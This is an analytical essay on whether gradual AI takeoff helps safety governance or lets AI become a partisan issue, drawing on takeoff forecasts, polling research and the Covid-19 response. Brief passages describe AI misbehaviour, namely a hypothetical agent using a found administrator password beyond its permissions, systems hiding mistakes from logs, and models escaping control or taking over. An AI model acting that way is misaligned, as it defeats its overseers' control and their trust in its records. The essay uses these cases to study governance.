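# Does gradual AI progress make safety governance easier or more politically polarized?

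## What gradual progress and political polarization mean

AI safety governance consists of the laws, standards and agreements governments use to try to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. It usually targets frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. If AI improves gradually, over many years, lawmakers can see how weaker systems go wrong and write rules before stronger ones exist. But parties, companies and voters also have time to take sides, until a subject on which most people agreed divides left and right.

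Suppose two otherwise identical countries both end up with AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe. People in one have watched AI improve for ten years before that point, and people in the other for two. The first country has had eight more years to prepare, but it could be worse governed when the dangerous systems arrive if its politicians spent those years turning views on safety rules into a test of party loyalty. Most of the evidence on this possibility comes from the United States, and some of it may not apply to countries with many parties and coalition governments.

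### Three meanings of "gradual"

Someone who calls AI progress gradual may mean that dangerous AI is far off, that going from useful AI to overwhelmingly powerful AI takes a long time, or that capability grows without sudden jumps. One of these claims can be true when another is false, and treating them as the same causes much confusion.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond human ability. In gradual progress, or slow takeoff, weaker but already important AI systems are in wide use for years before the most dangerous ones exist. In a fast takeoff, dangerous capability arrives within days to months, with little warning from earlier systems. Either kind of takeoff could begin soon or many years from now. Dangerous AI might be fifteen years off, with fourteen quiet years and then a one-year takeoff, or eight years off, with a takeoff that takes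 up six of them. The second case leaves less time overall but much more time in which legislators can see important AI systems in use, and that time probably matters more for the politics of AI.

Smooth progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is close in height to the points a millimetre away but the slope is still steep. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argued in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024) that a smooth takeoff may well arrive sooner than a sharp one. On a smooth path, developers use each generation of AI to help build the next, so progress compounds from early on, whereas on a sharp path they don't seriously apply AI to AI development until near the end. Raemon worried that policymakers would hear "slow" and conclude that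 they had plenty of time.

Older definitions add to the confusion. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. On that scale, a ten-year takeoff is barely slow and a two-year takeoff is moderate.

### Christiano's output test

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test that avoids arguing over what counts as intelligent. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.)

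At a steady annual growth rate g, output doubles in n years when (1 + g)ⁿ = 2. Doubling in eight years takes growth of about 9% a year, in four years about 19%, in two years about 41%, and in one year 100%. World output is growing much more slowly than any of these rates. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) gives the International Monetary Fund's growth figure for 2025 as 3.5% and its forecast for 2026 as 3.1%. At 3.1%, output takes about 23 years to double.

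Growth need not be steady, of course. Here are three invented paths that all end with output doubling in the fifth year:

| Path | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total growth, years 1–4 | Takeoff by the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% | 157% | Slow |
| B | 3% | 5% | 10% | 40% | 100% | 67% | Fast |
| C | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 100% | 13% | Fast |

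The labels "slow" and "fast" are only a loose guide to how much political warning a takeoff gives. Path A counts as slow, yet it goes from near-ordinary growth to annual doubling in five years, a little longer than one US presidential term, which can be a short time for lawmaking. On Path B, which counts as fast, output grows by two thirds in the preceding four years. No government could miss a boom that large, so even a fast takeoff can come with a year or two of clear warning.

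AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied this test to estimates of world output going far back into prehistory, checking whether output had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one apparent case, between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, and a probable one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The estimates for those periods are very rough, but no later period qualifies, including the Industrial Revolution. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore have no precedent in about five thousand years.

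A more practical difficulty is that AI can improve steadily for years while remaining too small a part of the economy to have much effect on total output. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, another LessWrong post, raised this objection, and Christiano answered it with a simple model in which AI does the same kinds of work as people, people produce 1 unit of output a year, and AI's output triples annually. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 1 unit to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years earlier AI produced only 1/81 of a unit, so the total rose from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years. With a little ordinary growth in what people produce, that is a doubling, so the takeoff is just barely slow. If AI's output instead quadruples each year, the one-year doubling comes when AI goes from half a unit to 2. Over the four years before that, the total rises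 only from about 1 to 1.5, so the takeoff is fast even though growth is continuous.

Christiano also thought that people and AI working together would produce more than the sum of their separate outputs, which would make AI's effects appear earlier in economic data and a slow takeoff more likely. Even so, the reply raised Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with nearly all of it on paths close to the boundary between slow and fast.

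Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, rejected the terms of the test. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, growth stays at around 5% a year and then everybody dies within seconds, without a period of spectacular growth first. If that is right, economic statistics would give no warning. Growth of 3.1% in 2026 is compatible with every view in this dispute. A four-year doubling of economic output would settle the dispute in favour of a slow takeoff, but a long run of ordinary growth would leave it unresolved.

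### Polarization, salience and dislike

"Polarization" has at least as many meanings as "gradual" does. *Putting the affect into affective polarisation* (Bakker and Lelkes, 2024) describes a population as polarized to the degree that its opinions cluster towards two ends, with few people in the middle. By that standard the American public has not polarized much, since the spread of opinion on policy has stayed fairly stable. But Americans have sorted by party. There used to be plenty of liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats, whereas today an American's party is a good guide to their views on most issues.

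Issue polarization involves both ideas: supporters of different parties hold opposed positions on an issue, with few people between them. The usual way to look for it in a poll is the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between Democrats and Republicans giving the same answer to the same question. The gap and the average move independently, as an invented country with two equally large parties makes clear. Suppose a pollster asks whether people are worried about AI:

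| | Party A worried | Party B worried | National average | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Concern rises in both parties | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| The parties separate | 60% | 20% | 40% | 40 points |
| Both happen at once | 90% | 50% | 70% | 40 points |

The national average shows worry rising sharply in the second row and staying flat in the third, so it misses the fact that the third row should alarm anyone hoping for a bipartisan law. In the last row, concern has risen in both parties, which should help a safety bill, but a wide gap has also opened between them, which should make it harder to pass. Whether the bill passes depends on things the poll doesn't measure.

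The gap between the parties is also a limited measure of issue polarization. If 90% of one party and 60% of the other support a rule, the gap is 30 points even though majorities of both support it. And the gap can be zero when each party is bitterly divided internally, or when people agree that AI is worrying but disagree completely about what to do.

Legislators can deadlock over a bill that most voters in both parties would accept. *Do Polarization Narratives Apply to Politics on the Periphery*, a study of Atlantic Canada, notes that researchers have found much stronger evidence of polarization among politicians than among the public. Polls alone would not reveal such a deadlock, so voting records and the fate of particular bills matter as well.

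Political scientists call dislike of the other party affective polarization. People can agree on AI policy and still loathe each other's party, but that dislike can spread to new subjects. *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans' Political Beliefs*, a study of responses to Covid-19, found that hostility to the other party had little effect on opinions about issues that were already partisan, but did politicize apparently neutral ones. Existing hostility might therefore be enough to make AI a party issue, even if AI generated none of its own.

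Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. Because attention is scarce, a recession or a pandemic can push immigration out of people's minds without changing anyone's view of it. Salience is also hard to measure, as the political scientists Alex Kustov and James Dennison point out in an explainer for Good Authority (2024). Pollsters commonly ask people to name the most important problem facing the country, but the answers reflect both how much people care about an issue and how badly they think it is going. If pollsters instead ask how important each issue is to the respondent personally, people can say that everything is very important.

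When AI has low salience, meaning few voters care about it, politicians have little reason to fight over it or to spend effort on it. When salience rises, a party with issue ownership (the public's belief that it handles the issue better than its rival) gains by talking about it more. Small groups who care intensely can also outweigh a large, lukewarm majority. Kustov and Dennison use this to explain why gun control and immigration reform keep failing in the United States despite majority support in polls. A law on frontier models could fail for the same reason, even with 75% support in both parties.

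### Why nobody can observe the comparison

Judging the effect of gradual progress means comparing a risk that arrives slowly with the same risk arriving quickly. There is only one history of AI, so nobody will see both. Comparing countries or American states doesn't solve this, because the same frontier models reach most of them at about the same time. France and Canada, for example, have different politics, but AI has improved at about the same pace in both.

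Comparing one country with itself over time is more tempting but can also mislead. A country will nearly always have more AI laws after four years of progress than after one, because its legislature has had more sessions. How well the rules match the danger when it arrives matters more, and a country can pass laws every year while falling further behind. Changes in the partisan gap are just as hard to interpret, because over four years a country may also have had a change of president, a recession or a war. American voters had also been sorting themselves by party for decades before pollsters asked them about chatbots.

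Any collection of past cases also has a selection bias towards dangers that gave people time to react, because no one would be around to record how governance fared if a very fast takeoff had ended in disaster.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Experimenters can vary how quickly a danger grows in a laboratory game, or which party endorses a message about AI. Polls and legislative records show what has happened during AI progress so far, and the histories of ozone depletion and climate change show how people responded to other slow dangers. Each of these sources covers part of the comparison, so a conclusion deserves more trust when several of them support it.

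### How fast AI is moving, and how far forecasts differ

AI has already made about four years of highly visible progress. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the chatbot could hold a conversation and draft short pieces of text or code. As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents that carry out long, multi-step tasks with little supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

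The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that forecasters disagree about what comes next, mostly about how long the takeoff will last. A decade ago people argued over whether human-level AI was twenty years away or more than a hundred. Now even many who doubt that AI threatens human survival expect something they would call human-level AI within five or ten years. Cotra asks how quickly physical technology would advance if AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in 2028. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would improve itself far beyond human ability within months, and soon afterwards deliver technologies that would have taken people centuries. In what Cotra counts as the slow view, AI has to automate factories and chip-making as well as research, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within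 years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all. They think AI will keep growth in the richest economies at about 2% a year for a while longer, or perhaps add half a percentage point.

In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could do all of them. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gave about a 25% chance that this would take less than a year, 50% less than three years, and 80% less than ten, assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2100. These odds came before most of the progress just described, so they are more useful to show the range of possible timelines than as a current estimate.

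Official economic forecasts are near the sceptical end for now. ABC News reported that in October 2026 the IMF assumed the boom in demand for AI would moderate, but that its head, Kristalina Georgieva, called AI "a slow moving tsunami, but tsunami nonetheless" and estimated that it would eventually affect around 40% of jobs worldwide.

Which of the two imagined countries the real world resembles depends on these differences. If AI took over scientific work in the middle of 2028, as in Cotra's illustration, the public would have seen about five and a half years of progress since ChatGPT, and on the fast view most of the time for ordinary lawmaking would already be gone. If the sceptics are right, ten years is an underestimate, and the rules and party lines still have a long time to form.

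## The argument that more time makes governance easier

Suppose an AI agent at a small bank uses an administrator's password it found in an old file to do part of a task it lacks permission for. No customer loses money, but the bank's engineers report the incident, and other companies find similar ones in their own logs. Two years later, a regulator requires developers to test for this behaviour before release. Three years after that, a far more capable system fails the test, and its developer fixes the problem before any power company can install the system. If the more capable system had arrived in the same month as the bank's agent, the regulator would not have had time to require the test.

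The argument that more time helps generalizes this story. It depends on four claims:

1. Weaker AI systems fail in ways that resemble the failures of later, dangerous ones.
2. People notice those failures and take them seriously.
3. Institutions learn from the failures and act before the dangerous systems arrive.
4. The rules and methods they produce still work on the later systems.

If each claim independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 41% (0.8⁴). But defenders don't need all four to be likely to hold together. They are comparing gradual progress with a fast takeoff, in which institutions have almost no chance to learn, and even badly run institutions might do better with six years than with six weeks. A critic has to show that the extra time would achieve very little or would itself do harm.

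### Where the extra time comes from

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build slightly worse versions of extremely powerful AI first. Those versions would speed up economic growth and change the military balance. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano therefore expected weaker systems to have radically transformed the world before the most powerful ones existed. Governments could then observe the effects of the weaker systems first. However, Christiano did not conclude that a slow takeoff would be easier to manage, since it brings its own problems, such as large-scale coordination.

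Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that the speed of takeoff affects who does safety research. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does today, so the people who were worried from the start do most of the research. In a slow takeoff, milder versions of the same problems appear in commercial products, and many people who have never worried about extinction work on them too, if only because an AI that ignores instructions is hard to sell. Those who worried early can then concentrate on the problems that companies neglect. A slow takeoff should therefore lead to far more safety research, but it also brings in many people with other reasons to care what the rules say.

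Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect extra time for governance even if AI improves very quickly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of AI methods from diffusion, the spread of AI products through businesses and public services. They think benefits and risks come mainly from use, so the timing of both depends largely on how fast AI spreads. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity figures, because owners had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

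Diffusion is likely to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, and failures like that make hospitals careful. Meanwhile, regulators can respond to what goes wrong. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, they introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. Steamboat companies, meatpackers and airlines all once competed in ways that made them less safe, and Narayanan and Kapoor credit regulation with ending this by making companies bear the costs. Governments did learn in these cases, but much of the learning came after people had died, and that approach is poorly suited to a danger that may allow only one mistake.

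The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected in 2025 that AI would start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that the most aggressive users set the pace, however careful everyone else is. Hospitals may spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided to adopt it. Another found that AI use among legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. The group cares most about adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. An AI company has plenty of expertise and few rules to follow, so it can use its newest model for AI research immediately, and capability could advance a long way before an ordinary firm has changed its procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor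 had explicitly left military AI out of their analysis.

The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. An AI that misreads medical scans does most of its harm after hospitals adopt it, so slow adoption gives health regulators time. A model that escapes its developer's control during testing, or helps someone attack a water system, can do harm without such adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), noting that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organizational change. Slow adoption therefore gives governments a good deal of time to regulate AI in particular industries, but much less to regulate frontier models.

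### Do early failures resemble later ones?

OpenAI once trained an AI to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by rewarding it for points. The AI learned to go round in circles collecting turbo boosts instead of finishing the race. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has used this example to show that how useful a failure is depends on the lesson people draw from it. They could conclude that one training method with particular settings goes wrong on one level of one game, which is too narrow to help with other systems, or that AI systems sometimes aren't beneficial, which is true but too vague to act on. A more useful lesson, which would apply to a company's accounts as well as a boat race, is that a system trained to maximize a score may find ways to score that its makers never wanted.

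Some failures could become harder to see as AI systems improve. When an AI tries clumsily to hide a mistake, its developer gets a warning, but a skilful attempt leaves nothing in the log. A regulator who saw reported incidents falling wouldn't know whether AI had become safer or better at hiding its mistakes.

Some failures may also have no early version. For example, an AI that has learned to value humans might later come to understand the world in terms of atoms, with unpredictable effects on its goals. Shah expected that this would either not be a problem or show up first in systems less general than people. This guess is reasonable, but it comes close to assuming what the argument needs to prove.

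### Small steps and quiet years

Before the first nuclear test, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reviewed fears that its collider might destroy the Earth. Each project had an obvious point by which to do the review. A company that releases a slightly better AI model every few months has no such point, and each release looks much like the previous one, which did no great harm. Developers could make very large advances in small steps without ever doing the review they would have done before a single large advance.

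Small risks add up. If each of 50 releases has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If careful review cuts the risk of each release to 0.1%, the total falls to about 5%. Small steps make review easier because engineers can compare a new model with one they already understand. But this only helps if they keep reviewing each release carefully, and after 30 uneventful releases it is hard to persuade anyone to delay the next one.

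Years without a catastrophe also make worried people look alarmist, and sometimes that judgment is fair. Someone who thinks AI is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 10% chance of catastrophe every year should, after ten quiet years, lower the probability of the dangerous case from 50% to about 26%. But if AI becomes dangerous only above a level of ability it hasn't yet reached, ten quiet years are expected either way, and the probability should stay at 50%. Many of the people most worried about advanced AI believe something like this, so a quiet decade is poor evidence against them, though it could still lead others to stop listening to them.

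Michael Parekh wrote in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (September 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which AI agents had done things nobody asked for, and that OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July. Parekh thought governments were mostly debating, drafting and waiting. If that is right, acting on failures is currently a bigger problem than noticing them.

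### Can rules arrive in time and still fit?

*The Coming AI Backlash* (McGuire, 2026) cites two studies that found the capabilities of leading models doubling about every four months since 2024. At that rate, they would double six times during a two-year Congress, a 64-fold increase. That number is only a rough guide because capability isn't a simple quantity, but a bill drafted at the start of a Congress could easily describe systems that few people still use by the end.

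Even a takeoff that many would call slow may leave little time for governance. Davidson's middle estimate for its length was about three years, and Astral Codex Ten adds that in the model, AI far exceeds human ability within another year. A law that took two years to pass and two more to come into force would use up that whole period. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that Christiano, whose work did much to make people expect a slow takeoff and who is now on OpenAI's board, warned of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months.

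Governments can't easily gain much more time by keeping dangerous models from the public. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

Rules also have to keep working after the technology changes. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to the 2025 essay, calls for institutions that can "react nimbly to unforeseeable impacts" rather than rely on prediction. That favours building institutions' general abilities over writing detailed rules. A law listing the dangerous behaviours of 2026 would probably become outdated, but an agency with staff who can test new models, access to companies' incident records and money to respond would be about as useful in 2030 as now.

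### Covid-19 as a preview

A slow AI takeoff is supposed to let institutions learn from experience, act on warning signs and reach a timely consensus that the problem is serious. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna argued that the pandemic, a growing danger that experts had predicted, had offered all of these opportunities and that most institutions had wasted them.

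Governments had experience of SARS and other epidemics, but they failed to adapt the lessons to COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. Experts had warned for years that a coronavirus outbreak was likely, yet most governments didn't stock up on medical supplies. Western countries then had at least a month to prepare while the virus spread in China, and most still failed to buy enough protective equipment or build up testing. These precautions were cheap and the danger was familiar, so Krakovna thought the failure was a bad sign for how governments would handle AI, a danger that is less tangible and less well understood.

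Consensus on the danger also came late. In March 2020 people were still calling the coronavirus overblown and "just like the flu". Playing down the danger seemed prudent, and calling for early action seemed like panic. Krakovna expected the same with AI, with people dismissing each new advance as not real AI. Krakovna wasn't sure that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless institutions became more competent first.

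On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps in the debate over the coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from the virus's exponential spread. "Base-raters" doubted the very bad scenarios because most of the world, most of the time, doesn't change very quickly. The AI Futures Project sees the same reasoning in people who dismiss catastrophic AI risks as speculative. Base-raters are often right, as Cowen pointed out, which makes it hard to persuade them when they are wrong.

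Shah thought the comparison with Covid was too gloomy. Most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for the virus, but it would be more than fast enough for a slow takeoff, when decision-makers should have several years. But Shah also thought gradual AI progress might never produce the crisis atmosphere that made governments act within two months.

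Shah also objected that Covid had brought many new problems, including broken supply chains and the first long stay-at-home orders in most of the United States. Shah expected the underlying causes of misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers didn't intend), however, to stay much the same as systems grew more powerful. Raemon was extremely surprised that anyone would expect fewer new problems from AI than from a pandemic. Shah explained that the comparison was with the last couple of years before the point of no return, when people would already have seen weaker versions of the problem. Shah conceded that governments had also failed at old, well-understood tasks, so novelty couldn't excuse them. Krakovna added that anyone expecting a global respiratory pandemic could have predicted a shortage of protective equipment.

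Shah and Krakovna also disagreed about prevention. Shah argued that developers can decline to deploy a misaligned AI, whereas nobody can stop new diseases from appearing. Krakovna replied that governments can reduce contact with wild animals and tighten laboratory safety. Shah agreed that this lowers the odds, but thought it unclear whether governments had done especially badly at prevention, given what they knew before Covid. Shah was willing to defend a probability of extinction below 80%, and probably below 50%, in a slow takeoff, arguing that countries could agree not to build powerful AI if alignment proved impossible.

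Matthew Barnett, another participant in the discussion, thought the pandemic looked more like a fast takeoff. The virus became enormously important within months of appearing, but in a slow takeoff AI would already be doing a lot of economically important work worldwide. Barnett expected AI's effects to be as obvious as those of cars, whereas it took months of careful data analysis to establish that Covid was worse than seasonal flu. Many people also cared less about Covid because it was natural and mostly killed the old.

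Krakovna granted some of this, including that epidemics don't become steadily more severe the way AI systems become more capable, and wasn't very confident in the analogy overall. But Krakovna compared the response during 2020 to a takeoff lasting months, and the world's readiness before 2020 to a slow takeoff. Krakovna also didn't think obvious economic effects would produce agreement about future danger. If every home had a general-purpose robot, some people would worry more, and others would say their own robot wasn't trying to take over the world. Krakovna expected the share of people who take the risk seriously to rise steadily, but didn't expect a broad consensus until late.

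The period before 2020 is the hardest for optimists to explain, because governments had years of warning and still neglected cheap precautions. Shah's point about the two-month response and Barnett's about the virus's sudden arrival concern the outbreak itself, so they don't explain this earlier neglect. The warning may still have helped, since the same governments might have done far worse against a kind of disease that nobody had seen before.

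Krakovna found mixed evidence in later variants about whether institutions improve with practice. Britain delayed its lockdown against the Alpha variant because politicians didn't want to cancel Christmas, and Britain and Canada imposed travel bans against Omicron when it was already spreading locally. But governments generally acted faster against Omicron than against the original virus. Krakovna was therefore somewhat hopeful that institutions would respond better to warning signs that resemble earlier ones, and suggested that limited AI disasters could give them similar practice. The later anonymous post *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* used the whole pandemic to make a middling forecast of partial fixes, no ban on advanced AI and a lot of misinformation once AI affects real politics.

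### What the argument needs from politics

Several years of warning help only if a government can use them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan says of preparation for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." Narayanan and Kapoor are less optimistic about the United States in their 2026 essay. They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, which requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. But they think the country is bad at all three because it has spent decades accumulating veto points, places where someone can block a decision. They had not yet seen concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, where they agree with people who are far more worried about AI.

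Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but say that institutions also need serious reform. If ordinary lawmaking fails, the president is likely to act alone instead, for example by using emergency powers over AI companies. Such powers are quick to use but just as quick for the next president to drop.

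Adapting to gradual progress also requires reaching agreement repeatedly. A country needs a first law, then money to enforce it, then amendments as AI systems change. Six years of takeoff would include three congressional elections and at least one presidential election, and the rules would have to stay in force through all of them. That requires enough support from politicians in both parties that a new majority has little reason to repeal the rules. Voters in both parties must also be willing to believe the same reports of AI failures. An agency with broad powers to deal with unforeseen problems needs even more trust, because each party has to accept that its opponents will sometimes run it.

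If consensus arrives as late as it did with Covid, some legislators will also have to act before most voters see the need, and risk looking foolish. That risk is smaller if the other party won't attack them for it. Wei Dai, another commenter on Krakovna's post, predicted, however, that AI risk itself would become politicized.

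## The argument that more time makes AI a party issue

In a 2020 reply to *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Wei Dai argued that AI risk is likely to become politicized because dangerous AI will easily find human allies who get in the way of an effective response. Those allies needn't want a catastrophe. They could be shareholders in the company that makes a flawed system, workers whose jobs depend on it, or voters who like using it and distrust the people calling for a recall. A system that had been used in offices for six years would have many more such defenders than one that reached catastrophic ability within weeks.

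Dai, who was also more pessimistic than Krakovna, thought that more competent institutions would require large reforms of democracy itself. Everyone already knows politics works badly, Dai argued, so people would have found any easy fix by now. Krakovna replied that a slow takeoff might offer a new way to repair institutions, with help from powerful but not fully general AI, but wasn't sure how well that would work.

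Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, compares AI with nuclear power in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* (2025). Nuclear power looked like an engineering success in the mid-1950s, then ran into decades of political trouble. Its growth in the United States stalled after the accident at Three Mile Island. Leicht expects accidents to do similar damage to support for AI, but also thinks AI could become a party issue without an accident.

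Technology executives had publicly allied themselves with the Republicans, so a returning Democratic majority might undo Republican AI policy regardless of its merits. Leicht warned that advocates who learn to talk like Republicans start to sound Republican to Democrats. Fear of job losses could also make AI a party issue. A fairly small union of longshoremen defeated port automation in the United States, and AI threatens programmers, analysts and other office workers, who are richer, more numerous and more visible. Their fears would be useful to any party seeking voters, and Leicht thought the Democrats might well take them up because they needed a new message and had long defended existing jobs.

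Leicht thought some politicization was unavoidable because AI would eventually matter to voters, but that people in policy could speed it up or slow it down. Most of the events in this account, such as job losses and changes of government, need a period when AI is already important but hasn't yet overtaken everything else. A two-month takeoff might not include a single election. Leicht didn't recommend hurrying, though, because a frightened and chaotic transition could do lasting damage even if superintelligence soon followed.

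### How an issue comes to divide the parties

Most issues never divide the parties in any lasting way. Carmines and Stimson (1986), in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, set out how the exceptions do, in four steps:

1. Politicians in the two parties take visibly different positions.
2. Voters notice the difference.
3. Voters with strong views on the issue come to like one party more and the other less.
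4. Party membership and opinion on the issue line up, as some people switch parties and new voters choose theirs accordingly.

Their test case was racial desegregation. Just after the Second World War, Republicans in Congress were more liberal on it than Democrats, whose party still relied heavily on the South. In the 1958 Senate elections, liberal Democrats replaced many racially liberal northern Republicans, and from 1959 the old difference between the parties' voting records began to disappear. The public still hadn't noticed in 1960. When a survey that year asked which party was more likely to secure fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans, and 56% saw no difference. Perceptions shifted sharply just before the 1964 election, but the quarters of the public most liberal and most conservative on desegregation didn't clearly differ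 in how warmly they felt towards the parties until after it. By 1980 the parties had swapped places, and even southern Democrats in Congress were less conservative on race than Republicans as a whole.

Carmines and Stimson estimated that a change in Senate voting showed up in the views of ordinary party supporters about four years later, and a change in House voting about two years later. The exact lags are shaky, and less well supported than the order of events, because the surveys were mostly two years apart and the researchers filled some gaps by asking people which party they used to support. When they reran the analysis without the filled-in data, on 13 data points, Senate votes alone explained only 12% of the variation in how quickly party supporters moved apart.

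They also found that noticing a difference between the parties affected which party people supported only through their feelings about the parties. If that holds for AI, voters could learn that the parties disagree about testing frontier models and not care. But once a divide starts to form, it may keep growing even if the issue gets less attention. Party supporters continued to separate over race in the 1970s, when the issue was less prominent, and Carmines and Stimson attribute this partly to new voters replacing old ones. A party divide over AI that forms during two years of intense debate could likewise deepen over the next several years, even if the debate dies down.

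Carmines and Stimson thought their theory would apply to other issues and countries. But race is unusually deep-rooted in American politics, and AI policy may never stir feelings as strong. They also didn't think politicians could divide the public at will. Politicians send a huge number of signals, and voters ignore most of them.

John Zaller, another political scientist, has a theory of how the remaining signals reach people and shape their opinions. In his model, people receive political messages in proportion to how much attention they pay, accept those from sources they trust, and draw on whatever comes to mind when a pollster asks for an opinion. These messages include party cues, which signal where a party or its leaders stand and which supporters use to form their own views. The best-informed people hear the most cues, so they should be the most reliably partisan.

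Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, illustrates this with a 2008 survey of registered voters. In the best-informed quarter, 84% of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of the rest. Of those who wanted to pull out of Iraq, 63% supported government action on global warming, compared with 11% of those who wanted to stay. No obvious principle connects the Iraq war to carbon emissions. Zaller concedes that a single survey can't prove people copied these positions from their leaders, but the positions look like a set that people acquired together. An opinion on AI testing could join that set, and people would then hold it mainly because it marks which side they are on.

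Zaller has since had second thoughts that weaken the argument. Later research by Gabriel Lenz found that partisans adopt their leaders' positions but give them little weight when they vote. If so, Republicans and Democrats could give pollsters opposite answers about AI while neither group punished a legislator for compromising. Zaller also now thinks politicians choose many of their positions by guessing what the public will want. A politician who expects AI to frighten voters in both parties has little reason to publicly oppose safety rules.

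### What needs time, and what needs only a signal

A leader can complete the first step in a day. *Dividers, not uniters* (2008), political scientist Frances Lee's study of the Senate from 1981 to 2004, found that the parties voted further apart on items from the president's agenda than on other items, even after accounting for their subject. On issues where the parties had no clear ideological positions, 39% of Senate votes split along party lines, compared with 56% when the president had taken a position, according to Lee's figures in Mother Jones' *Polarization and Presidents* (2010). The opposition gains little from helping a president succeed, even with a bill it might otherwise have liked. So a president who champions or attacks AI safety could make a bipartisan bill harder to pass.

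Supporters can follow their leaders almost as quickly. Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, interviewed the same Danish voters five times in 2010–11, hoping to capture a change in a party's position. During that period, major parties, including the prime minister's, announced a 50% cut to a widely used unemployment insurance programme and, later, the abolition of a popular early retirement scheme. On both issues, their supporters shifted towards the party's new position by about 15 percentage points relative to similar voters whose parties hadn't changed position. In one case, the interviews before and after the announcement were less than two months apart. Many of these supporters went from opposing a cut to supporting it, even though it could cost them money.

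If voters will do this with their own pensions, they may well do it with rules for frontier models, which few of them have thought about. Denmark has many parties, so the effect can be this fast outside two-party systems too. But voters are much more likely to notice a dramatic reversal by a prime minister's party than most statements about AI policy.

Studies seem to disagree about who follows party cues. *Policy Polarization among Party Elites and the Significance of Political Awareness* found that as American party leaders moved apart over several decades, only well-informed citizens became more partisan in their opinions. In *Who Toes the Party Line?*, an experiment on an unfamiliar issue, Kam found that less politically aware people relied on party cues, while more aware people relied on their own values. The likely explanation is that an experimenter shows everyone the cue, while in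 ordinary life inattentive people never hear it. They would follow their party on AI if they knew where it stood, but they could take years to find out.

Leaders can therefore take a position and persuade attentive supporters quickly, but reaching everyone else, attaching strong feelings to the issue and changing who joins each party take longer. Gradual progress allows time for these slower steps and gives leaders more occasions, such as a wave of layoffs or a primary campaign, to send the first signal. A fast takeoff could still polarize the issue. If a president and the opposition took opposite sides in the first week of an AI crisis, Congress and the most attentive voters, who matter most for emergency legislation, could divide within the month.

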